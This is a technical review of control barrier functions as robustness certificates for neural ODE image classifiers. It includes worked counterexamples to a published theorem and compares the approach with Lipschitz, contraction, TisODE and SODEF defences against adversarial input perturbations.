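# Control barrier functions as robustness certificates for training neural networks against input perturbations

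## Background: input perturbations, networks as flows, and barrier functions

A control barrier function is a tool from control theory, the branch of engineering that deals with steering systems such as cars, aircraft and robots. It assigns each state of the system a number that is zero or positive if the state is acceptable and negative otherwise. A limit on how fast that number may fall then proves that the system never leaves the acceptable region. Since 2022, researchers have used such functions in training neural networks. They treat the network's computation as the system and a small change to its input as the disturbance, and they aim to prove that no such change can produce a wrong or unsafe output. In the central paper, *Certifiably Robust Neural ODE With Learning-Based Barrier Function*, Yang, Jia and colleagues (2023) trained a classifier together with the barrier function meant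 to protect it.

### Small changes to the input

An image classifier takes in thousands of numbers, one for each colour value of each pixel, computes a score for every class, and outputs the class with the highest score. Adding a small change δ to the input x can change the output even though a person sees the same picture. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy showed this on the image classifier GoogLeNet in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014). Shifting each input value by 0.007, about the smallest step that an 8-bit image can record, changed the predicted class.

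Their explanation is mostly arithmetic. Suppose a linear score is a weighted sum of n inputs, and the weights have average size m. If an attacker can move each input by at most ε, moving them all by ε in the direction that raises the sum increases the score by εmn. With ε and m fixed, this increase grows in proportion to n. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 inputs, so with m = 0.05 and ε = 8/255, the score moves by about 4.8, although no pixel value moves by more than eight of its 255 levels. Random noise of the same size mostly cancels out. If every weight has size 0.05, moving each input up or down by ε at random typically shifts the score by about 0.09.

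The same gap appears in training. Goodfellow and colleagues attacked a network that classifies handwritten digits, with ε = 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, and it misclassified 89.4% of the altered images. Training on randomly perturbed digits reduced the error only to 86.2%, while training on images generated by the attack reduced it to 17.9%. Barrier training uses sampled perturbations to represent all of them, so it can easily miss the harmful ones if it samples at random.

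It is less clear how well the linear account fits deep networks. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested the account's main assumption, that a network behaves linearly around an input. It reports that the original and attacked inputs lie in different linear regions, and that the network is less linear along the attack direction than along a random one. The sum εmn shows that many tiny changes can add up, but it does not fully explain why attacks on deep networks succeed.

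To define robustness precisely, researchers fix a set of allowed perturbations, usually all δ whose size in some norm is at most ε. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single input, so ‖δ‖∞ ≤ 8/255 lets every pixel value change by up to eight levels at once. The ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length, which limits the changes taken together. On a 3,072-value image, a perturbation that uses the whole ℓ∞ allowance of 8/255 has an ℓ2 length of about 1.7, more than three times the ℓ2 limit of 0.5 that is common in tests on such images. Robustness figures are therefore hard to interpret without the norm and ε used.

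### Surviving an attack and having a certificate

The classification margin is the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class. A classifier is robust at x if the margin stays positive for every allowed δ, so the task is to find the smallest margin over all such δ. Finding it exactly is NP-hard (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026, *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*), and in practice researchers use two approaches.

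One way to test robustness is to attack the network. The standard attack, projected gradient descent (PGD), repeatedly changes the input by a small step in the direction that most increases the network's loss, then moves the result back into the allowed set if it falls outside. If PGD finds an input in this set that the network gets wrong, the network is not robust at x. If it finds none, a different attack or more steps of PGD might still succeed, so the failed attack doesn't prove robustness.

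A certificate is a provable lower bound on the smallest margin. Interval bound propagation is a simple way to compute one. It starts from the lowest and highest values each input can take, computes the range of values each unit in the first layer can then take, and continues layer by layer to the scores. The intervals contain every value the network can reach and usually many it cannot, so a positive lower bound proves robustness, while a negative one is inconclusive. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026) therefore counts an example as certified only when the lower bounds on its margins against all other classes are positive. Certified accuracy is the share of test inputs that pass such a check.

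The two measures can differ greatly for the same network. Melis and colleagues trained one network on attacks and a second, of the same design, to imitate the first while keeping its own interval bounds tight. They tested both on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, at ‖δ‖∞ ≤ 8/255.

| Network | Correct on clean images | Survives a suite of attacks | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|
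| Trained on attacks | 73.55% | 41.99% | about 0% |
| Trained with interval bounds as well | 53.69% | 36.69% | 35.84% |

The zero means that the verifier could not prove the network robust on any of the first ten images within its limit of 1,000 seconds. This does not show that the network fails on them. For the second network, almost every image that survived attack also has a proof of robustness, but ordinary accuracy is twenty percentage points lower.

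### Networks as flows

Barrier functions describe things that move through time, and a classifier does not obviously do that. The link is the residual network, a common design in which each layer adds a correction to what it receives:

z_{k+1} = z_k + f(z_k, θ_k)

Here z_k is the hidden state, the list of numbers that layer k passes on, and θ_k are the layer's weights. The textbook *The Elements of Differentiable Programming* (2024) describes such a network as parameterising the changes from layer to layer. The update above is one step of Euler's method, which approximates the solution of a differential equation with short straight lines. *Neural Ordinary Differential Equations*, by Chen, Rubanova and colleagues (2018), takes the limit of more layers and smaller steps, where the stack of layers becomes a continuous motion, dz/dt = f(z, t, θ). The network learns f, and a numerical solver computes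 where the motion ends. On handwritten digits, their model had an error rate of 0.42% with 0.22 million parameters, compared with 0.41% for a residual network with 0.60 million.

In Yang and colleagues' classifier, an input layer φ turns the image x into a starting state z(0) = φ(x). The state then follows the flow ż = f_θ(z), where ż is the rate of change of z in time and f_θ stays the same throughout. At time T, a readout multiplies z(T) by a matrix W to get the class scores. An input perturbation δ moves the starting state from φ(x) to φ(x + δ) but doesn't change f_θ. Robustness therefore depends on where states that start near φ(x) end up at time T.

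The size of that cloud depends on the input layer φ. The Lipschitz constant of a function is the largest factor by which the function can amplify a change in its input. If φ has Lipschitz constant L, a perturbation of size ε moves the starting state by at most Lε. Some training methods penalise the Lipschitz constant throughout the network.

Neural ODEs have a reputation for being robust without special training. Yang and colleagues cite work that attributes this to the trajectories of such a flow never crossing. This argument is strong in one dimension, where a trajectory between two others has to stay between them, but in a hidden state with many dimensions a trajectory can go around the others. Experiments also give reason for doubt. In *Adversarial Robustness of Stabilized NeuralODEs Might be from Obfuscated Gradients*, Huang, Yu and colleagues (2020) trained ordinary neural ODEs on CIFAR-10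 with different solvers and attacked them with PGD at ‖δ‖∞ ≤ 0.031. With a solver that adapts its step size, 42.69% of test images were still classified correctly after 20 attack steps and 13.14% after 1,000. With fixed-step solvers none were, although accuracy on clean images was about 87% in every case. They explain that adaptive steps distort the gradient PGD follows, so PGD misses harmful perturbations that still exist; a test with a gradient-free attack supported this. Withstanding PGD is therefore weak evidence of robustness, particularly for neural ODEs, which strengthens the case for a certificate.

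### Safe sets and the barrier condition

A safe set is the set of acceptable states. For a classifier, these are the states that give the correct class, and the classification margin is the natural way to measure whether a state is one of them. A barrier function h satisfies h(z) ≥ 0 exactly when z is in the safe set, and h(z) = 0 on the set's boundary. The set is forward invariant if no trajectory leaves it once inside.

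We can check this without following every trajectory because, by the chain rule, the rate of change of h along the flow is ḣ = ∇h(z)·f_θ(z), which depends only on the current state. The set is forward invariant if and only if ḣ ≥ 0 everywhere on its boundary, a result that *Control Barrier Functions* (Ames, Coogan and colleagues, 2019) traces to Nagumo in the 1940s. The theorem also requires that the gradient of h not vanish on the boundary, since otherwise the test can pass even when trajectories leave the set. For example, if the set is z ≥ 0, with h = z³ and the flow ż = −1, then ḣ is zero at z = 0, but the trajectory still leaves the set.

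Nagumo's test covers only the boundary, a thin surface that a training example will almost never hit exactly. The modern barrier condition extends it to the whole set:

ḣ ≥ −α(h)

The function α is an extended class K function, meaning that it is strictly increasing and α(0) = 0. Under the condition, h can decrease quickly deep inside the set, where h is large. The allowed rate of decrease shrinks toward the boundary and is zero at h = 0.

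With the simplest choice, α(h) = h, the proof takes two lines. The condition reads ḣ + h ≥ 0. Multiply by eᵗ, which is always positive, and the left side becomes the derivative of eᵗh(t). So eᵗh(t) never decreases, and

h(t) ≥ h(0)e⁻ᵗ

A trajectory that starts at h(0) = 0.5 has h of at least 0.184 at time 1, 0.068 at time 2 and 0.003 at time 5. This lower bound approaches zero but never reaches it. Choosing α(h) = 5h instead lets h approach zero much faster. The lower bound is then already 0.003 at time 1, but it stays positive.

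For other choices of α, h still cannot become negative, provided the condition also holds just outside the set. Suppose h did become negative. Then it was zero at some last moment and below zero for a stretch afterward. On that stretch −α(h) is positive, so h was rising, and it cannot have risen from zero to a negative number.

If a trajectory starts outside the safe set, as a badly perturbed input might, and the condition holds there too, h must rise. Ames and colleagues count this as a practical advantage, because noise or modelling errors may push a real system out of its safe set, and the condition then pushes it back towards the set. The speed of return matters for a network because its output is read at a fixed time T. With α(h) = h and h(0) = −0.5, the condition guarantees only h(T) ≥ −0.5e⁻ᵀ, which is negative at every finite T. An α that is steeper near zero can guarantee that the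 trajectory returns in finite time. For example, if α(h) = −√|h| for negative h, a trajectory with the same starting value is back in the set by time 1.42.

Computers work in steps, and so do ordinary residual networks. Replacing ḣ by the change over one step of length Δt turns ḣ ≥ −h into

h(z_{k+1}) ≥ (1 − γ)h(z_k), with γ = Δt and 0 < γ ≤ 1

Applying this k times gives h(z_k) ≥ (1 − γ)ᵏh(z_0). If h(z_0) = 0.5 and γ = 0.1, h is at least 0.174 after ten steps, close to the bound of 0.184 in the continuous case at time 1. At γ = 1, the condition requires only that the next state be safe. *BarrierBench* (Taheri, Taban and colleagues, 2025) uses a stricter discrete condition that amounts to γ = 0, under which h may never decrease.

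A proof for the continuous flow does not automatically cover the steps a solver takes. For example, the flow ż = −z with h = z satisfies the barrier condition exactly, and its trajectories never leave z ≥ 0. But one Euler step of length 1.5 takes z = 0.5 to −0.25.

Barrier functions resemble Lyapunov functions, an older tool for proving that a system settles at a target state. A Lyapunov function is zero at the target, positive everywhere else, and decreasing along every trajectory, which makes each of its nested sublevel sets forward invariant. A barrier function has to keep only one set forward invariant, so it restricts motion inside that set much less.

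### From certificates to trained weights

Barrier functions came into use for two different purposes. One was to prove that a given system is safe, as Prajna and Jadbabaie (2004) do in *Safety Verification of Hybrid Systems Using Barrier Certificates*. Their system ẋ = f(x, d) is fixed, apart from disturbances d that may take any value in a known range. In the sign convention used here, a barrier certificate is a function h that is zero or positive on all starting states, is negative on all unsafe states, and does not decrease wherever h = 0, whatever the disturbance. (Prajna and Jadbabaie write B for −h, and Garg, Usevitch and colleagues (2023), in *Advances in the Theory of Control Barrier Functions*, note that many papers likewise put the safe states where the function is zero or negative.) The method is appealing because it doesn't require computing which states the system can reach,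 since a single function separates them all from the unsafe region.

A control barrier function applies to a system with a control input. Ames and colleagues consider ẋ = f(x) + g(x)u, where u is an input such as a motor command, and require that at every state some available u satisfies ḣ ≥ −α(h). A controller then picks such a u, usually the one closest to the input it would otherwise have used. For example, suppose a robot moves along a line with a wall at x = 0, its velocity is u, and h = x. With α(h) = h, the condition becomes u ≥ −x. If the robot's planner outputs a velocity of −2 at x = 0.5, the controller sends −0.5 instead. The speed limit toward the wall shrinks with x, so the robot slows down as it gets closer.

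Papers use the term "barrier function" differently. *Handling Control System Uncertainty* (2026) drops the word "control" from "control barrier function" on the grounds that people who discuss barrier functions nearly always have control in mind, while *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* (2016) first treats barrier functions for a system ẋ = f(x) with no input.

A trained classifier is a system of that last type. Nothing steers z(t) between the input layer and the readout, so only the weights can be chosen. *Towards Robust Neural Networks via Close-loop Control* (Chen, Li and Zhang, 2021) describes ordinary training this way, treating the weights as control parameters that stay fixed once training ends and a perturbation as a change in the initial condition. Barrier training searches for weights θ that satisfy ∇h·f_θ ≥ −α(h) instead of searching for a safe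 u. Once training stops, f_θ is fixed, and h must serve as a barrier certificate.

Choosing parameters θ instead of a control input u makes the problem harder. A controller can choose a new u at every state, whereas training has to find a single θ that classifies well and satisfies the condition at every relevant state, for every class and every allowed perturbation. The choice of α can add to the difficulty. Ames and colleagues prove that if the safe set is closed and bounded and the gradient of h does not vanish on its boundary, any controller that keeps the set invariant satisfies the barrier condition for some α. Yang and colleagues fix α(h) = h in training, which can penalise a safe flow for approaching the boundary faster than this α allows.

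## A barrier function for a classifier

To certify a classifier at an image x with correct class y, Yang and colleagues start from the states in which a perturbed input can end up. Run the flow from x + δ for every allowed perturbation δ, and collect the hidden states at time T. Call this collection R(x). (Their definition starts the flow at x + δ itself, which fits a network without an input layer. With an input layer φ, the start is φ(x + δ).)

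The readout divides the space of hidden states into one region per class. The region C_y for class y contains every state z with [Wz]_y ≥ [Wz]_k for all other classes k, where [Wz]_k is the score of class k. A tie for the highest score counts as correct. Each inequality cuts the space along a flat surface through the origin, so C_y is a wedge with flat sides.

The robust set S(x, y) = R(x) ∩ C_y contains the final states that a perturbation can produce and that still give the right answer. The name is a little misleading, because the network is robust at x only if the robust set is the whole of R(x). If 99% of R(x) lies in C_y, some allowed perturbation still causes an error.

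For a realistic network, nobody can list every state in R(x), because there are infinitely many and computing each one requires running the solver. The barrier function is meant to remove the need to list them.

### The margin as the barrier

Theorem 1 of the paper places two conditions on a function h_y. First, its safe set, the states with h_y(z) ≥ 0, must contain the robust set and lie inside C_y. Second, for some extended class K function α, the barrier condition ḣ_y ≥ −α(h_y) must hold on the reachable states. If both conditions hold, then for every allowed δ there is a finite time T′ after which the perturbed trajectory stays in C_y.

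The condition on the safe set would allow one smaller than C_y, as long as it kept every correct final state. Yang and colleagues don't use this freedom. Their barrier is the classification margin:

h_y(z) = [Wz]_y − max over k ≠ y of [Wz]_k

The barrier is zero or positive exactly when class y has the highest score or ties for it, so the safe set equals C_y for any weights. The barrier uses the readout's matrix W, so it adds no parameters to the network. The only remaining difficulty is the barrier condition.

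Checking that condition at a given state is cheap. Write W_k for row k of W, and let k* be the runner-up, the wrong class with the highest score. As long as k* is ahead of the other wrong classes, the margin near z is the linear function (W_y − W_k*)·z. By the chain rule, its rate of change along the flow is

ḣ_y = (W_y − W_k*)·f_θ(z)

Suppose a network has two hidden values and three classes, and the rows of W are W_1 = (1, 0), W_2 = (0, 1) and W_3 = (−1, −1). At z = (1, 0.4) the scores are 1, 0.4 and −1.4, so class 2 is the runner-up and the margin of class 1 is 0.6. If the flow there is f_θ(z) = (−0.3, 0.2), the margin changes at a rate of −0.3 − 0.2 = −0.5. With α(h) = h, the condition requires a rate of at least −0.6, so it holds.

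With three or more classes, the margin is not differentiable where two wrong classes tie for second place, although Yang and colleagues describe it as differentiable everywhere. Their description holds for two classes. In the same network, the state z = (0.5, −0.25) gives scores of 0.5, −0.25 and −0.25, and a margin of 0.75. If the flow there is (−0.5, 0.5), the formula gives −1 with class 2 as the runner-up, which violates the condition, and −0.5 with class 3, which satisfies it. The margin's rate of change just after that moment is −1, because the score of class 2 is rising while that of class 3 stays level. In general, the rate just after a tie is the lowest value given by any of the tied classes, so the condition has to be checked for each of them.

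The theorem holds despite the creases because it only requires h_y to be differentiable almost everywhere. The paper doesn't explain why this is enough for the margin, but the argument is short. Along a trajectory, every score is a smooth function of time, and the highest wrong score has a derivative at almost every moment. If several wrong classes tie for the highest score at such a moment, the gap between the highest wrong score and each tied class's score is zero. The gap is never negative, so it is at a minimum and its derivative is zero. All the tied classes therefore give the same ḣ_y, and integrating ḣ_y over time still recovers the margin.

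### The readout cannot wait

The larger problem is that the theorem only covers what happens after T′, while the network outputs its answer at T. The theorem doesn't bound T′, which can differ between perturbations. If T = 1 and a perturbed trajectory enters C_y only at time 3, the network misclassifies that input.

Yang and colleagues partly acknowledge this in a remark after the theorem, where they write that a network in a wrong state recovers "asymptotically", provided T is large enough. But the theorem assumes the barrier condition only up to time T, so increasing T means checking the condition again over the added time. It also changes the final states of clean images, and the network learned to classify those images from their states at the old T.

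A finite T′ may not exist at all. The following counterexample is not from the paper. Let the hidden state be a single number z with the flow ż = −z, and let W have the entries 0.5 and −0.5, so that the margin of class 1 is simply z. The input x = 0.1 belongs to class 1, and δ may be anything between −0.6 and 0.6. Without a perturbation, z(T) = 0.1e⁻ᵀ and the answer is correct. The safe set equals C_1, and the barrier condition with α(h) = h holds at every state, because ḣ = −h exactly. Both conditions of the theorem are met. But δ = −0.6 moves the start to −0.5, and from there

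h(t) = −0.5e⁻ᵗ

The margin never reaches zero, so the network outputs class 2 however long it runs.

So Theorem 1 is false as stated, at least for α(h) = h, which Yang and colleagues use in training. Their letter leaves the proof to a longer online version. Any valid proof would need an assumption that is missing from the theorem's statement.

A comparison result shows what kind of assumption could work. Konda, Ames and Coogan, in *Characterizing Safety*, prove that if ḣ ≥ −α(h), then h(t) can never fall below the lowest solution w(t) of the equation ẇ = −α(w) with the same starting value. The question about a network with thousands of hidden values becomes a question about one number. Starting from a negative h(0), w needs the time

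∫ dw / |α(w)|, taken from h(0) to 0

to reach zero. If α(w) = w, the integrand grows like 1/|w| near zero and the integral is infinite. The same is true of every α whose slope stays bounded near zero. A finite T′ therefore requires an α that becomes infinitely steep there, or some change to the condition itself.

Control theorists know this limitation well. The corresponding theorem of Ames and colleagues, whose survey the letter cites for barrier functions, states only that the safe set is asymptotically stable, meaning trajectories from outside approach it. It gives no arrival time. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Finite-time Convergent Control Barrier Functions with Feasibility Guarantees*, likewise note that under the usual condition, a system starting outside its safe set may not reach it by a desired time.

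### Meeting a deadline

One remedy is a steeper α. Srinivasan, Santoyo and Coogan (2020), in *Continuous Reachability Task Transition Using Control Barrier Functions*, study robots that must reach one region before they set off for the next, so approaching a region forever is no use to them. They use the condition

ḣ ≥ −γ·sign(h)·|h|^ρ, with γ > 0 and 0 ≤ ρ < 1

Outside the set, this makes |h|^(1−ρ) shrink at a rate of at least γ(1−ρ), a constant, so it reaches zero by time |h(0)|^(1−ρ) / (γ(1−ρ)). *Control Barrier Functions for Abstraction-Free Control Synthesis under Temporal Logic Constraints* (2020) gives the same formula. With γ = 1, a state that starts at h = −0.5 may need until time 9.3 if ρ = 0.9, compared with about 1.41 if ρ = 0.5 (the square root). To guarantee arrival by T = 1 from the same start with ρ = 0.5, γ must be at least about 1.41.

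Li and colleagues object that such a steep α can make a controller chatter, or switch rapidly back and forth at the boundary. A trained network has no controller, but the steep α still restricts its flow. In an ordinary network, f_θ has a finite Lipschitz constant, so if h were not changing at some point on the boundary, it could rise just outside that point only at a rate roughly proportional to |h|. When |h| is close to zero, that rate is less than √|h|, so the condition with ρ = 0.5 would fail. The network can therefore satisfy the condition only if its flow crosses the boundary inward at a strictly positive speed.

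Li and colleagues prefer to keep α linear and aim past the boundary. They pick a margin r > 0 and a rate k > 0 and require

ḣ ≥ −k(h − r)

The state now approaches h = r instead of h = 0, and it passes zero on the way. The same two-line proof as for the ordinary condition gives

h(t) ≥ r − (r − h(0))e^(−kt)

Yang and colleagues' training loss contains a margin of this kind, with k = 1, so their training aims at a stronger condition than the one in their theorem. Whether it is strong enough depends on the margin r, the initial value h(0) and the time T at which the network is read. With r = 0.1 and h(0) = −0.5, the bound is 0.1 − 0.6e⁻ᵗ. It becomes positive after ln 6 ≈ 1.79 time units, so a finite T′ exists. At T = 1 the bound is about −0.12, so it gives no guarantee for a network read at that time. The margin would have to be at least about 0.29 for the bound to be nonnegative at T = 1.

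The table compares these conditions for a state that starts at h = −0.5.

| Condition while h is negative | Guaranteed h at T = 1 | Guaranteed to reach zero by |
|---|---|---|
| ḣ ≥ −h | −0.18 | never |
| ḣ ≥ −5h | −0.003 | never |
| ḣ ≥ √\|h\| | −0.04 | 1.41 |
| ḣ ≥ −(h − 0.1) | −0.12 | 1.79 |
| ḣ ≥ −5(h − 0.1) | 0.096 | 0.36 |

The last row places a much stricter condition on the flow. At h = −0.5 the margin must rise at a rate of at least 3, compared with 0.6 in the row above. Deep inside the safe set, a larger k instead loosens the condition by letting h fall faster. A single linear α therefore can't impose a strict condition both on states that need to recover and on states that are already safe.

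### Which states the condition has to cover

Theorem 1 is somewhat unclear about where the barrier condition must hold. The condition covers times from 0 to T, but only states in R(x), which contains only final states. Read literally, the condition would apply to the end of a trajectory and to little of the path before it.

That would be far too weak, as a rotating flow shows. Let the hidden state be (z₁, z₂), with ż₁ = −4z₂ and ż₂ = 4z₁, and let the margin of the correct class be h = z₁. A trajectory that starts at (0.5, 0) has h(t) = 0.5cos(4t). It starts inside C_y, leaves at t ≈ 0.39, and has h ≈ −0.33 when the output is read at T = 1, so the input is misclassified. The final state still satisfies ḣ ≥ −h, because h is rising there at a rate of about 1.51.

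The comparison argument adds up changes in h from time 0 onward, so the condition has to hold at every state a perturbed trajectory passes through. These states form a tube that starts as the set of perturbed inputs and ends as R(x). During training, Yang and colleagues evaluate the condition only at final states, which leaves most of the tube unchecked.

The theorem also defines h_y only on C_y, where it is never negative if it is the margin. Read literally, this means the condition would not apply to the states that need to recover. Konda and colleagues show that restricting the condition to the safe set can even fail to guarantee invariance. Their example is again h = x³ with ẋ = −1, whose trajectories leave the set x ≥ 0. Inside the set, this system satisfies the barrier condition with α(h) = 3h^(2/3), which is an acceptable choice of α. The failure shows up only when the condition is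 checked outside the set. The margin avoids this problem because its gradient, W_y − W_k*, is never zero unless two rows of W are identical. If the condition holds throughout C_y, trajectories that start inside C_y stay there, but this guarantees nothing for trajectories that start outside.

Another of their examples shows that a set can be forward invariant even if states outside it never return. Under the flow ẋ = x with h = x, the set x ≥ 0 is forward invariant because positive values only grow. Negative values move away from the set. A state that starts at −0.01 is at −0.027 by time 1 and at −1.48 by time 5. No extended class K function satisfies the barrier condition for this system, because any such function would require h to rise everywhere outside the set, where it falls.

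Even an unperturbed image may start outside the region C_y for its correct class, because a flow that affects the classifier's decisions must carry some states from one region to another. To see why, suppose that C_y were forward invariant for every class y, over the whole space of hidden states. Every starting state lies in one of these regions and would have to stay there. Apart from ties, the network would then give the same answer as the readout at time 0, and the flow would not affect the decision. Correctly classifying an image that starts outside its region therefore depends on recovery, which forward invariance does not guarantee.

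The network also cannot bring every state into every region. With two classes, the margin of class 2 is the negative of the margin of class 1. If a state lies in the tubes of both a class 1 image and a class 2 image, then with α(h) = h, the condition for class 1 is ḣ₁ ≥ −h₁ and the condition for class 2 is ḣ₁ ≤ −h₁. Both hold only if ḣ₁ = −h₁, which is the flow of the counterexample above, and that flow approaches the decision boundary but never crosses it. If we add any positive margin r to both conditions, no flow can satisfy them. The tubes of different classes therefore must not overlap, and each condition must apply only to the tube of its own class. Starting every trajectory on the decision boundary, at h = 0, removes the need for recovery but not the conflict at shared states.

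Yang and colleagues' approach can still give a valid certificate at time T if we state the assumptions in full. Let m be the lowest margin at which any perturbed trajectory starts. If ḣ ≥ −k(h − r) holds along the whole tube up to time T, the network is robust at x whenever

r ≥ −m / (e^(kT) − 1)

If m is zero or positive, r = 0 is enough. A lower bound on m is easy to compute if we know the Lipschitz constant L of the input layer. For perturbations of Euclidean length at most ε, the starting margin falls by at most DLε, where D is the greatest length of W_y − W_j over the wrong classes j. With a clean starting margin of 0.2, D = 2, L = 1 and ε = 0.35, m is at least −0.5, which for k = 1 and T = 1 again requires r of about 0.29. The condition along the tube is hard to verify because it has to hold at infinitely many states, and any finite set of samples leaves gaps between them.

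## Penalising harmful output changes versus penalising all of them

The barrier condition limits how fast the margin may fall but does not otherwise constrain the hidden state's motion. Yang and colleagues present this as the main advantage of their method over earlier ways of making neural ODEs robust. Nearly every perturbation changes the final state z(T), but they argue that the change matters only when the state is near the decision boundary and moves towards it. If the state moves parallel to the boundary or away from it, the predicted class stays the same, so penalising such motion restricts the network for no benefit. They also argue that a complex classification task sometimes needs different outputs for similar inputs, and that pulling all outputs together makes this harder to achieve.

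### A stretch that does no harm

A two-dimensional flow shows how much a general restraint can waste. Let the hidden state be (z₁, z₂), with

ż₁ = 0, ż₂ = 2.303 z₂

and let the answer be correct as long as z₁ ≥ 0. In one time unit z₂ grows by a factor of e^2.303 ≈ 10, so the input (x₁, x₂) ends at (x₁, 10x₂). The input x = (1, 0) doesn't move, and its final state is at distance 1 from the decision boundary.

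The Lipschitz constant of the whole map is 10, so a perturbation of length ε moves the final state by at most 10ε. The state cannot cross the boundary if 10ε is at most 1, so the certified radius is 0.1.

The barrier function h = z₁ has zero rate of change everywhere, so ḣ ≥ −h holds throughout the safe set, and a trajectory that starts in the set stays there. Every perturbation of length up to 1 keeps x₁ ≥ 0, so the barrier certifies a radius of 1. This is the true radius, because any longer step in the direction (−1, 0) produces an error. The Lipschitz certificate is valid but ten times too small, because it allows for a tenfold stretch towards the boundary, while the flow stretches only parallel to it.

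### Methods that restrain every change

Lipschitz regularisation is the most direct way to limit all output changes, whether harmful or not. In *Training robust neural networks using Lipschitz bounds*, Pauli, Koch and colleagues (2020) minimise the usual training loss plus μL², where L is an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant from the input to the class scores and μ sets the trade-off between the two terms. They compute L with a semidefinite program, a convex optimisation problem with a constraint on the eigenvalues of a matrix. A second version of their method fixes L in advance and enforces it throughout training.

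On handwritten digits, with a network of 50 hidden units, the penalty reduced the bound from 96.6 to 8.74 and accuracy from 96.65% to 96.45%. An ordinary penalty on the size of the weights gave a similar bound, 9.49, but an accuracy of 90.58%. At first sight, penalising all output changes has almost no drawback on this task except longer training, which took 2,566 seconds instead of 56.

However, a smaller L doesn't necessarily mean a more robust classifier, because what matters is the ratio of the margin to L. Dividing every score by eleven would also reduce the bound from 96.6 to about 8.8, but the margins would shrink by the same factor, so no prediction or robust radius would change. In Pauli and colleagues' experiment, the cross-entropy loss, which rises as margins shrink, only rose from 0.09 to 0.20. This suggests that the margins shrank much less than the bound did, and that at least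 part of the improvement is real.

A milder penalty ignores small changes. Usama and Chang (2018), in *Towards Robust Neural Networks with Lipschitz Continuity*, add random noise to each training image, divide the change in the output by the change in the input, and penalise this ratio only above a chosen limit. With one setting, this raised a CIFAR-10 network's accuracy from 38.28% to 63.01% on images with Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.3, but lowered it from 92.77% to 88.86% on clean images. The limit is the same in all directions, and it applies only to the sampled perturbations, so it provides no robustness certificate.

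For neural ODEs, researchers have instead restrained the flow. A flow is contractive if any two of its trajectories approach each other exponentially fast:

‖z̃(t) − z(t)‖ ≤ Ce^(−ρt) ‖z̃(0) − z(0)‖, with C > 0 and ρ > 0

Zakwan, Xu and Ferrari-Trecate (2022), in *Robust Classification using Contractive Hamiltonian Neural ODEs*, build f_θ from equations for physical systems that lose energy. They add enough damping to make the flow contractive whatever the trained weights are, and recompute it after each weight update. With eight layers, their network classified 89.01% of clean handwritten digits correctly, compared with 97.28% for a residual network. Under Gaussian noise of variance 0.05, their network classified 86.33% correctly and the residual network 32.99%. They did not report tests against attacks, and random noise can be much less harmful than an attack of the same size.

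Contraction has the same scaling problem as a small L. The flow ż = −ρz is contractive but never changes the sign of z₁, so in the example above every answer and robust radius would be the same as with no flow. It shrinks the perturbation and the distance to the boundary by the same factor. A contractive flow improves robustness only if it shrinks perturbations more than it shrinks the gaps between classes, which the definition of contraction doesn't require. Zakwan and colleagues acknowledge that contraction may limit a network's flexibility, and consider some loss of flexibility unavoidable for robustness.

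*On Robustness of Neural Ordinary Differential Equations* (Yan, Du and colleagues, 2019) presents TisODE, a method that penalises motion after the readout time T. For each training input, it continues the flow from T to 2T and adds the total motion in that period to the loss. The penalty is motivated by the case where a perturbed state lies further along the same trajectory, at z(T′). Because f_θ does not depend on time, this state ends at z(T + T′) instead of z(T). If T′ is at most T, the change in the output is no larger than the motion between T and 2T.

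The argument covers only perturbations that lie along the trajectory. A trajectory is a single curve, so in a space with many dimensions almost no perturbation lies on it. Kang, Ding and colleagues (2021), in *Stable Neural ODE with Lyapunov-Stable Equilibrium Points for Defending Against Adversarial Attacks*, give the simple counterexample of a flow that never moves. It satisfies all of TisODE's constraints, yet passes every perturbation on at full size. Yan and colleagues' results fit this criticism, since the penalty improved accuracy under PGD by less than three percentage points in each of their tests.

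Kang and colleagues' alternative, SODEF, is designed to place each starting state close to a stable equilibrium, a point where the flow stops and to which nearby states return. Training constrains the speed ‖f_θ(z(0))‖ to be small, so that the state starts near an equilibrium. It also constrains the matrix of partial derivatives of f_θ so that each diagonal entry is negative and larger in magnitude than the combined magnitudes of the other entries in its row. By a standard theorem, every eigenvalue then has a negative real part, which makes the equilibrium stable.

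These constraints apply to averages over the data, so individual images can violate them. Even where they hold, they don't give the size of the region from which states return. *FxTS-Net* (2024) also points out that this line of work aims at exponential stability, although the network must produce its output at a fixed time. This is the same deadline problem as in Theorem 1.

Kang and colleagues also space the classes as far apart as possible by fixing the directions of the readout matrix's rows. On CIFAR-10, this change alone raised an ordinary neural ODE's accuracy under PGD with ε = 0.1 from 7.8% to 14.7%, and lowered its clean accuracy from 87.0% to 85.0%. The change adjusts the boundaries between classes but does not restrain the flow.

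The table applies each method to the harmless flow of the example, read out at T = 1.

| Method | What it restrains | Effect on the example |
|---|---|---|
| Lipschitz regularisation | The largest amplification of any input change | Penalises the tenfold stretch of z₂ |
| Contraction | The distance between any two trajectories | Forbids the stretch, and also requires differences in z₁ to shrink |
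| TisODE | Motion between T and 2T | No penalty at (1, 0), but the input (1, 0.1) moves by 9 and is penalised |
| SODEF | Starting states away from a stable equilibrium | Rejects (1, 0), which is an equilibrium but not a stable one |
| Barrier condition with h = z₁ | Falls in the margin | No penalty |

### Bounding the margin instead of the whole output

The example is unfair to Lipschitz bounds in one respect because a Lipschitz method can bound the margin alone instead of the whole output. The margin z₁ has a Lipschitz constant of 1, and dividing the margin at x by this constant gives a radius of 1, the same as the barrier gives. The tenfold gap therefore comes from ignoring the decision boundary.

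Fazlyab, Entesari and colleagues (2023), in *Certified Robustness via Dynamic Margin Maximization and Improved Lipschitz Regularization*, do this for real classifiers. For the correct class y and each other class i, they bound the Lipschitz constant L_yi of the difference between the two scores. Writing s_k for the score of class k, the certified radius is

R(x) = min over i ≠ y of (s_y(x) − s_i(x)) / L_yi

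When two class scores move in opposite directions, their difference can change by up to √2 times the length of the output change, so a Lipschitz bound L on the whole output gives a constant of √2·L for every pair. Bounding each difference directly gives a smaller constant. In a network trained on handwritten digits, it lowered the average from 419.83 to 64.10, which makes the certified radius about 6.5 times larger for a given margin. On CIFAR-10 the average fell from 23.43 to 11.26, which makes the radius only about twice as large.

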